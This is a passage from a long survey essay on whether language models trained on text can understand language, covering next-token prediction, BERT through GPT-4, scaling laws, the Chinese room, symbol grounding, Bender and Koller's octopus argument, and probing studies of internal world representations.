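H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. D(p‖q) measures the gap between the true probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are the same. A shortcut therefore cannot reach the lowest possible loss if its probabilities differ from the true ones on any text that can occur. If the text before the last page of a detective novel points to the butler, a perfect predictor gives the butler's name a high probability.

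Radford and colleagues, including Sutskever, made the same point about tasks. If the training text contains a passage, a question and its answer, the loss on the answer is part of the loss on the whole text. A model that reaches the minimum loss on the whole text therefore also reaches the minimum on the answer, without being told which words are the answer. In a simplified setting, they found that large enough models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training.

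The argument concerns the minimum loss, and real models are far from it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, saw no sign that their models were getting close to the entropy of text. Away from the minimum, a lower loss can come from anything that helps prediction, including spelling, clichés and the habits of particular websites. In a 100,000-token detective novel with five suspects, a model that has not tracked the plot gives each name a probability of 0.2 and has a loss of 1.61 nats on the token that names the culprit. A model that has identified the culprit has almost no loss on that token, which lowers its average loss over the book by about 0.000016 nats.

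A defender can reply that following a plot also helps a model predict many other things, such as who is in the room and what they would say there. And once a model has learned spelling and clichés, more of the remaining loss is on words that depend on the situation. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what a model will learn in training, and the mathematics does not specify how large a model must be to learn to follow a plot.

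Accurate prediction does not show how a model gets its predictions. Two networks can give the same probabilities on every text they have been tested on and still differ on a new story. People also often write things that are false, and a perfect predictor would have to reproduce the claim that Al Gore invented the internet wherever people tend to write it. Even a very good model of what produced the text is therefore partly a model of people's mistakes. To get true answers from it, someone still has to word the prompt so that a true continuation is likely, or train the model further.

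### From BERT to GPT-4

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the first of these models to greatly improve scores on reading tests. Pretraining selects 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces most of them with a blank, and trains BERT to predict the originals from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. BERT also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. For each task, the researchers then added a small output layer and briefly trained the whole network on labelled examples.

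On the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, BERT reached an F1 of 83.1, which was 5.1 points above the best earlier system and 6.4 below people. It had almost no task-specific design, while the earlier systems had elaborate designs made for question answering. After pretraining, the question-answering model took around half an hour to train on one of Google's AI chips.

Devlin and colleagues also pretrained a smaller BERT on the same text but let it use only the words to the left, and its F1 on the original SQuAD fell from 87.9 to 77.8. The form of the prediction task therefore mattered a lot at that size. Network size also mattered. On a test of whether two sentences say the same thing, a network with 24 layers scored 87.8% and one with three layers scored 79.8%. This was surprising because the test had only 3,600 labelled training examples, and people generally expected a large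 network to need a lot of labelled data.

In 2019, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, without any labelled examples. To test it on question answering, they gave it a document, a conversation about the document and a marker for the next answer, and let it continue the text. On this test, called CoQA, GPT-2 scored an F1 of 55, where people score about 89. It matched or beat three of the four comparison systems, which had been trained on more than 127,000 questions with answers.

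Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 often used simple tricks to answer questions, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document. It scored 70.7% on Winograd schemas, and only one schema had appeared in its training text in a context that gave away the answer. The researchers had removed non-English pages from that text, which left about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than experiments in translation without translated pairs normally used. Surprisingly, GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly, with a BLEU score of 11.5 against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated pairs.

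All four sizes of GPT-2 still fitted their training text poorly, which suggested that larger ones would do better. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured how much better. They trained many transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on up to about 22 billion tokens of web text, and found that the loss followed a power law. With N parameters and enough data:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

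"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) gives a formula in which doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. At GPT-2's size of 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% for the token that came next. At 175 billion parameters it gives 1.60, or 20%. The second figure is an extrapolation to a model more than a hundred times larger than any trained for the paper.

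A similar law held for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that the returns are modest, and treats a scaling law as a local empirical model with a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new computing on larger models and little on more text, but *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted different coefficients in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing model size and text about equally.

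In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and a design close to GPT-2's. OpenAI reported that its loss departed only slightly, if at all, from the power law. On CoQA, the conversation test, GPT-3 scored an F1 of 85 when given a few worked examples in its input. Its parameters stayed the same, so this was in-context learning. A hundredfold increase in size had raised the score from GPT-2's 55 to within about four points of the human score.

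GPT-3 failed other tests of the same general kind. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, which is more or less the question about "pen", it scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT did far better after training on labelled examples, so GPT-3 may have had the information but been unable to use it in that format. It is hard to tell from its answers alone whether it lacked the information or could not use it.

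GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, a US college admission test, which OpenAI placed at the 93rd percentile of test takers. It also reported a 4 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which includes free-response questions. The exam resembles Russell's chemistry test, but without the textbook.

GPT-4 is a less clean experiment than GPT-3 because OpenAI did not disclose its size, its data or how much computing it took. OpenAI said that the model was a transformer pretrained to predict the next token and then trained further on human ratings. OpenAI thought the exam scores came mainly from pretraining, since the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after the further training, but outsiders couldn't check whether some undisclosed idea had also helped.

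### Breakthrough or engineering

In his interview with Ford, Russell had distinguished conceptual breakthroughs from demonstrations. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the press called it a breakthrough. Russell called it a demonstration of algorithms designed 30 years earlier and run on faster and faster machines. In his view, the breakthroughs were ideas such as how to look ahead, and the alpha-beta algorithm, which reduces the number of moves a program has to search.

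By this standard GPT-3 and GPT-4 look a lot like Deep Blue, and the question is which idea played the role that alpha-beta search played in Deep Blue. Those who think the transformer was a conceptual breakthrough can point to controlled comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on the same text as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well, but they could not match transformers of the same size on later tokens. Keeping track of earlier text helps more with later tokens, so the transformer's design seems to have supplied something that the LSTMs lacked. BERT scored ten points lower when it could look only to the left, which suggests that ideas about how to train also mattered.

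Pretraining also changed how researchers thought about language understanding. In 2018, most would have tried to improve a model's reading by collecting questions and answers or by designing a network for the task. Few had tried to get the same ability by training a model to predict text at scale.

Most of the components of transformer language models predate 2017. By 1980, researchers were calculating the probability of a text as a product of next-word probabilities, and in 2003 Bengio and colleagues used a neural network to estimate those probabilities. Attention came from a 2014 paper on translation, and researchers had already used it within a single text for reading comprehension before 2017. By 2015, they were also pretraining text models and then adapting them. The only novelty Vaswani and colleagues claimed was that their network relied entirely on attention.

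The transformer's design is not specific to language, and other researchers later used nearly the same network for images and protein sequences. Russell had asked for a way to turn language into structures that a program can reason over, and a transformer has no such method built in. If it forms such structures, it does so through training, and its designers did not have to know what they would be. Its equations do not explain how words refer to things.

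I think the second view is right about premise 4, which concerned ideas about meaning, reference and modelling the world. The transformer is an important invention, but it concerns how to move information around a network quickly. The LSTM comparison doesn't change that, though it shows that the choice of network mattered for more than speed. Nobody has trained an LSTM with GPT-3's computing budget, so we don't know whether more computing would have closed the gap.

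Russell's remark that the missing breakthroughs have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines holds up poorly whether the transformer was the breakthrough or only engineering. If it was the breakthrough, machines had a great deal to do with it, because its inventors wanted a design that could use many processors at once. If it was only engineering, then reading scores rose from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly because a known design got more data and computing, which he said would not happen. The transformer was also a year old when he spoke to Ford, and he still listed language as unsolved.

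Russell's defenders can make two arguments. The first is that the scores don't show understanding, which HANS and the word-sense test give some support for. The second is that he was right about forecasting dates. In 2016 nobody could have predicted the transformer from a chart of chip speeds, and even the scaling laws predict only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues' formula let a forecaster in 2020 estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but not determine whether that model could say why Mr. Thompson slapped his pocket.

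## Whether text alone can give meaning and reference, 1980 to 2026

GPT-3, which learned from text alone, scored within about four points of people on a test of answering questions about a conversation. Some philosophers and linguists think no such result can bear on understanding, because a system trained only on text has nothing to connect its words to. If they are right, language models lack something that more data and computing power can't supply. Their argument began as an attack on the story programs that Schank's group wrote in the 1970s.

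### A room and a dictionary

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, all in Chinese. Searle looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules call for, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

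Some critics said that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This reply is less decisive than it looks because Searle would answer no if asked in English whether he understands Chinese, but yes if asked in Chinese, and he gives no independent reason to believe only the English answer.

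Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and he wouldn't know they came from a camera.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that the Chinese room only tests intuition. They imagined a man waving a magnet in a dark room. A moving magnet makes electromagnetic waves, and light consists of such waves, yet the room stays dark. It would be a mistake to conclude that light isn't electromagnetic, because the man's waves are of a kind no one can see. The Churchlands thought research, rather than a thought experiment, would have to settle whether manipulating symbols can produce understanding.

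Searle assumes that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so his argument has little bearing on premise 4, the claim that understanding language, in the sense that matters for human-level AI, requires new ideas.

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, rather than to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed that some basic symbols must be tied to categories the system can pick out with its senses. It could then learn other words by combining these symbols. For example, a child who can recognize horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognize the first zebra she sees. So Harnad gave text a large role, provided that some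 of its words are already connected to the world.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller applied this line of argument to language models in 2020. Searle had granted that the answers would be perfect, but they claimed that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test.

Their relation M, which pairs expressions with communicative intents, works together with a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", C links "Napoleon" to the emperor, and the listener works out from the situation that he should put a hand inside his coat. Both relations connect language to something outside it, since even a standing meaning needs some way to be checked against the world.

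In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

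While A chats about her day, the octopus probably passes for B. When she invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A mentioned ropes and nails. Finally, a bear chases A. She has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

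Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 their bear-attack example as a prompt. One completion advised the victim to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. When they prompted it with "Three plus five equals", the completions included seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that such a problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

Bender and Koller also proposed two smaller thought experiments that don't test creativity. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever seeing a program's output, and is then asked to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs that are not matched to the text, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller called these tests ridiculous and said that this was their point, because the training data lack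 what the tests require.

They found support in studies of children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning babies picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a few sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but weaker evidence about a network that trains on text containing far more words than any child could hear, and that might find patterns a child would never need.

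### The step that carries the conclusion

The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text observes only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data about only one of its sides.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Step 1 is a definition and step 2 describes the kind of model in question, so the conclusion depends on step 3. Step 3 holds when the two sides are unrelated. A list of telephone numbers, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the owners' names. Step 3 is doubtful when one side shapes the other, and Bender and Koller themselves describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic forms. A projection loses information but seldom all of it, just as you can learn something about an object from its shadow.

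Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a learner might recover human concepts from text because those concepts produced it, just as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the motion of the moon because gravity produced that motion. A mathematical result shows that the geometry of certain dynamical systems with many dimensions can be reconstructed from measurements of a single dimension over time. This doesn't prove anything about English, but it makes it hard to say in advance what a learner can't recover.

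A weaker version of step 3 still holds. More than one arrangement of the world may fit the text equally well, however much text there is. If someone could swap all the objects for others that stand in the same relations, every sentence would remain just as true, and the text alone could not rule out the swap. How much this matters depends on how many such swaps a rich body of text allows.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, suggests that the octopus could choose the simplest theory of life above the water that explains the messages. Astronomers did something similar with planets they couldn't touch, though they could decide where to look. In his questions for students, Guerzhoy points out that the octopus isn't completely cut off. It could notice which words appear in messages sent at night or when the tide turns, and start to infer meanings from that. A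 language model lacks even this much shared experience, although some of its text comes with dates.

Bender and Koller expected the objection that there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system that lacks meaning can only memorize. A learner that finds a rule doesn't need to memorize every pair, just as a child can add without having memorized every sum.

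They were less certain about translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. Alternatively, accurate translation might not require understanding, the opposite of what Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960.

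### What assertions can teach

The Java example had an obvious gap, because code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that check other code. A line such as "assert x == 3" states a value, and programmers mostly write such lines when they are true. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could work out the meaning of Java from these tests if its designers equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They counted this as partial grounding.

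Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out mathematically how far assertions can take a learner. They let it ask any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" and always get the right answer. This is more than any real model gets from its training text. The learner must then turn each expression e into a representation μ(e), and a separate procedure δ has to decide from two representations whether the expressions are equal in a context κ:

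⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ ⇔ δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ)

The left side is true exactly when e and e′ have the same value in κ. If the equivalence holds for all expressions and contexts, the learner has captured the relations among the language's meanings.

Consider first a language that is *strongly transparent*, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Simple arithmetic is an example, because 2+6 is always 8. The proof that the learner succeeds is short:

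1. List all possible strings in a fixed order, with shorter ones first.
2. Given an expression, go down the list and ask of each string whether it has the same value.
3. Stop at the first yes, and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

Given 2+6 or 4+4, the learner stops at "8". Expressions with the same value always get the same number, and the search always ends because every expression equals itself.

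The proof fails when a word's value depends on its context. Suppose a function returns whether n < M, where n has different values in different programs and M is a constant that could be any number or infinity. The learner asks many questions, and the largest number in any of them is 1,000. It gets the same answers whether M is infinite or 1,001, so it builds the same representation in both cases. But for n = 1,001 the function is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The same problem arises however many questions the learner asks, because M could always be one more than the largest number it has tried. Pronouns also change their value with context, so natural language isn't strongly transparent.

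A human programmer given the same answers couldn't tell the two cases apart either. The result is a limit on the information in assertions, and it concerns perfect performance in every context, which nobody requires of a human reader. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code, if anything. Success in the transparent case is also limited, because the learner knows that 2+6 equals 8 but has learned only how meanings relate to each other, not how they connect to things in the world, such as eight coconuts.

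*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested trained models rather than ideal learners. It reports that the models' ability to capture meaning dropped substantially when the formal language was no longer transparent. It also found a similar difficulty with English sentences in which swapping two names for the same person can change whether the sentence is true. For example, someone can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does.

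### How the predictions fared

GPT-3 appeared a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), an essay on the dispute, recounts that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the prompts from their paper. GPT-3 answered the arithmetic correctly and, after some careful prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Guerzhoy counts the arithmetic as a failed prediction by Bender and Koller, which is fair, since GPT-3 was a pure language model.

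This did not refute the main thesis. Michael points out that the octopus was meant to illustrate the argument, not to be a test that a machine could pass. He takes the behavioural claim to be only that some test exists that a text-only system will fail, and Koller said in the discussion that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a system. Passing any finite number of tests cannot refute that claim. Unless the claim is limited to tests that use text, it is trivially true, because a text-only model cannot take in a picture.

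GPT-2's failures were also weak evidence. Michael observes that the model had learned only to continue web pages, where "Three plus five equals" may well introduce a joke or a character who can't add.

Michael also describes a 2015 meeting where someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She said it would mean that the challenge "is not the test we thought it was". She was arguably right about the test, but Michael notes that someone who always answers this way can never learn that they were wrong.

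### Parrots

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and an author using the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training text. People remember it for the phrase "stochastic parrot". The paper uses it for a language model because, it says, the model strings together forms it has seen, guided by probabilities about how they combine, with no reference to meaning. It says readers supply the meaning themselves, as A does when she takes the octopus's compliment as a real reply.

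The phrase combines two claims, that the model is trained only on forms and that it produces text by recombining pieces of what it has seen. The first claim was true of GPT-3. The second concerns what happens inside the network, which nobody can determine from the training data. Piantadosi and Hill reject the second claim, arguing that large models, unlike a parrot or a phone's autocomplete, have rich, structured internal states that cause what they write. Experiments on such states have since tested this, including one on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello.

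van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, include among the replies to the sceptics the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's case that the whole question is empirical. On this view, one can't infer from a network's design or its training data that it lacks grounding, and researchers have to examine the trained network. This is much the same as the Churchlands' answer to Searle, except that there are now trained networks to examine.

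### Meaning as a place in a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill also dispute step 1. They say the octopus argument assumes that reference determines meaning, and they give examples of phrases that mean something but refer to nothing. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" though nobody has ever seen one, and "perpetual motion machine" though such a machine is impossible.

Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the things it refers to. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only as an online record, and people would recognize each of these as a stamp without having considered it before. In every case, roughly, you pay for the stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to *conceptual role* theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, which for a stamp include payment, letters and delivery. When credit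 cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with one.

Church encoding, a scheme from logic, is one example. In it, "true" is a procedure that takes two things and returns the first, and "false" returns the second. The expression "p and q" is p applied to q and p, in that order. So "true and false" applies "true" to false and true, which returns the first, false. The other three combinations also come out right. The three procedures interact exactly as "true", "false" and "and" should, though nothing in the scheme refers to truth. Piantadosi and Hill think that a network could acquire concepts this way, when its internal states come to interact as the concepts do.

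They cite evidence that this happens to some extent. A model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to each other. After seeing a few examples tied to the world, large models could match their internal structure to the world's. Programs had also matched the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary, using only the shapes the vectors form.

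A bolder reply is that text may be enough even for reference. If the relations among words mirror the relations among things, a learner might match the two as one matches two maps of the same country with different labels. Translation makes this plausible, but it matches words to words. In the dog-counting example, the learner must match words to a stream of photographs without any labelled pairs, and a few such pairs would make the job far easier. In Harnad's terms, only a small number of words may need grounding first.

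The theory explains the meaning of "and" better than that of "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks parts of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. They treat reference as an optional aspect of meaning that matters more for some concepts than others. Its absence matters much more if a model has to help someone find a coconut than if it has to discuss contracts.

### Words with a history

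*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) defends the view that language models' words can refer. In its example, ants at a picnic happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student called Luke sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

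Luke had read one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and the description he believed fits Gödel, but he still referred to Peano when he used the name. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with *externalism*, a view Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, which holds that reference depends on things outside the speaker's head. Luke refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Likewise, many people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because people have long used the word for those trees and because they defer to people who know trees.

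Putnam's best-known example describes a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they were talking about different liquids. The example also shows that conceptual role isn't enough for reference, because the word's role was the same on both planets.

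A language model's training text consists of words with histories like this. If the model counts as a member of the language community, its "Peano" refers to Peano, whatever information it has about him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it is a member. They think the best reason for doubt is that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do, of the kind a small child has without being able to explain it. They leave open whether models have such an intention, and ask that models not be held to a higher standard than children.

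*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that one can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about it, so externalism removes the need for knowledge but not the need for intention. Kripke said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. This seems to be a correct reading of Kripke, and it moves the dispute to whether a network can intend anything, on which there is even less agreement.

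Whether a system's words refer matters less in practice than it seems to. If externalism covers the octopus, its "coconut" refers to coconuts, but it still can't help with the catapult. Similarly, Luke refers to Peano, but nobody would ask him for a lecture on Peano's work. Reference is easy to achieve on this account, and an examiner can't use its presence or absence to predict how a system will do on a test.

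### Vectors and what they are for

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask Harnad's question again about networks, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They complain that people use "grounding" for different things. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, lists the five kinds in the 2026 version of their work. For the word "coconut" they would be roughly:

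- *referential*: the system's representation is about coconuts
- *sensorimotor*: it is linked to how coconuts look and feel
- *relational*: it is linked to words such as "palm" and "shell"
- *communicative*: two speakers make sure that they mean the same coconut
- *epistemic*: it is linked to stored knowledge about coconuts

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem concerns referential grounding, and that such grounding has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to, by some chain of causes, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information from the system's history. Biologists use "function" similarly when they say hearts are for pumping blood, since pumping blood is why animals with hearts survived.

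Text can meet the first condition, because people who saw coconuts wrote it. The second is harder to meet, because pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict words, true or not. When people then rate a model's answers and further training favours the ones they prefer, that training selects partly for accuracy about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore make their case chiefly for models trained on human feedback. They also argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

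Raters often can't check the facts, so this training also rewards answers that merely sound right. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining, so on this account a model might gain reference at a stage that adds little to its scores. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related objection that, if referential grounding isn't evidence of understanding, it is unclear what grounding achieves, and the models might do just as well without it.

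### Images, tools and feedback

The 2020 argument was about text-only systems, but current models are no longer limited to text. Van Duijn and colleagues use "large language model" for systems that also process images and tool commands, and define agents as systems that act, observe the results and adapt. Whether this meets the demand for grounding depends on what each critic means by grounding.

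| Position | What it asks for | Text alone | With images, tools and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | More than running a program | No | No |
| Harnad | Basic words tied to things the system can pick out by its senses | No | Partly, for what it can recognize in pictures |
| Bender and Koller | Training data that include something outside language | No | Yes, as far as the data reflect people's intents |
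| Piantadosi and Hill | Internal states related as human concepts are | In large part | More fully |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Membership of a language community | Open | Open |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | States whose function is to carry information about the world | In limited domains | Yes, mainly through feedback |

Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn meaning from text augmented with grounding data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They even exempted models trained on labelled reading tests. Their thesis therefore doesn't predict that a model trained on captioned photographs and people's ratings must fail to learn meaning. Such a model may still not understand language, because it may have learned only part of the relation between expressions and communicative intent.

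Tools matter most for the Java example. A model that can run a program and read the output doesn't have to guess what the code does, and the output comes from the machine rather than from someone's description. A web search helps less, since it mostly returns more text. Human ratings are a poor substitute for what toddlers get, because the rater and the model aren't looking at the same object together.

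None of this would satisfy Searle, who would treat images and program outputs as more symbols to manipulate without understanding. But he also allowed that a system without understanding might answer perfectly, so his objection gives no reason to expect the models to fail at any task.

### Where opinion stands

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The respondents split almost exactly in half on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. They split just as evenly on a question closer to premise 4, whether solving the field's problems requires linguistic structure and built-in assumptions.

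The respondents in 2022 also guessed how their colleagues would answer. They greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling could solve practical problems, and underestimated the support for linguistic structure. The even split on understanding is harder to interpret, since two people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether to call that understanding.

The philosophical sides have moved closer, and both now trace the content models use to human practice. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded. A person can look at the snow to see what colour it is, while a model can only draw on what people have written about it. Rhee, who is more sympathetic, argues that events shape what people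 do and write, which in turn shapes the model's parameters and gives the model a derivative kind of reference, without human understanding. The two sides still disagree about whether this borrowed grounding counts as grounding. Bender, in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, still describes chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

Floridi and colleagues do make a prediction about performance. They hold that hallucinations, which they define as answers that go beyond what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable sources, are intrinsic to the way these models work. People make unsupported claims too, so the prediction supports premise 4 only if models keep making them more often than competent people do on the same questions.

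## What is found inside the models, 2021 to 2026

Marcus and Davis doubted that a network that learns the statistics of words would build a model of the situation a text describes. The network's answers alone can't settle this, because its training data may have included the story and its explanation. Since about 2021, researchers have looked for such a model in a network's activations, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer.

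### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network keeps track of where a wallet is. They write many short stories in which the wallet changes places, note where it is after each sentence, and run the network over the stories without changing its parameters. From each run they save the activation vector h at some layer and token. They then train a probe on some of the stories to predict the wallet's place from h, and test it on the rest. The simplest probe is linear:

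p(place | h) = softmax(Wh)

W is a matrix with one row for each possible place, and training the probe adjusts only W.

If a probe, a classifier trained on a network's internal state h, does well, then h contains the information in some form. But h usually preserves much of the input's wording, and a strong probe could work out the answer from that. Researchers therefore prefer weak probes, and compare the score with that of the same probe on an untrained network. Even if h contains the information, the network may not use it, as *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) warns.

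An intervention addresses this second problem. The researchers change h so that it encodes a different place, leave the text alone, and let the network finish its calculation. Since the input is the same, any change in the output must come from the edit. Random damage to h would change the output too, so the result is persuasive when the network writes what would be right if the wallet were in the new place.

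### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, did both with BART and T5, two transformers from 2019 that had learned from text alone. They trained the models further on two kinds of simple text. One kind listed what each of several beakers held, then gave instructions for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids. The other came from text adventure games with rooms, chests and keys. If a chest holds only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is then empty, although no sentence states this.

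The researchers took their account of meaning from linguistics. An *information state* is the set of all situations that fit the text so far, and each new sentence can rule some of them out. A statement such as "the chest is empty" is true if it holds in every remaining situation, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. The researchers trained a linear probe to recover these three values from the activations.

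| Percentage correct | One beaker | All beakers | One object or pair in the game | Whole game state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guessing that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The models therefore did keep a record of the state, but a poor one. Even in the game, the probe recovered the complete state only about half the time, on text that most people would find very easy. Most of the gain came from pretraining on ordinary text, since networks that had seen only the beaker instructions did no better than untrained ones.

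A beaker's final contents could be decoded from BART's and T5's internal representations of the words that first described it, especially the colour word, even though the pouring came later in the text. This is possible because the encoder in both models uses context from both directions, so later sentences can update the representation of an earlier description.

Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts with the same opening list. One then described draining the first beaker, and the other described draining the second. They replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description in the first text's activations with those from the second text's. The result represented a situation that neither text described, in which both beakers were empty, so a sensible next instruction would leave both alone. After the replacement, 75.4% of T5's instructions did so, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two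 texts with their original vectors.

Li, Nye and Andreas found that language models represented the situation in a very small world, and that changing this representation changed the output. The claim that statistics are no substitute for understanding had ruled this out. The researchers acknowledged that the world was small. Its scenes had a handful of objects, far fewer than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult would involve. They also could not tell whether the models' mistakes came from errors in the representation.

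### A board made of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, a different Li, with Hopkins and colleagues (2022), trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello, a board game whose state is simple enough to check completely. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap enemy discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. The transcripts list only the squares where players put their discs, not the board or which discs flipped. The network began with random parameters, and nobody told it that there was a board.

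After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million random legal games of Othello, its top-ranked next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on one of the four possible first squares. That copy's error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, hardly better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

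To edit the board, they adjusted the activation vector h instead of the probe:
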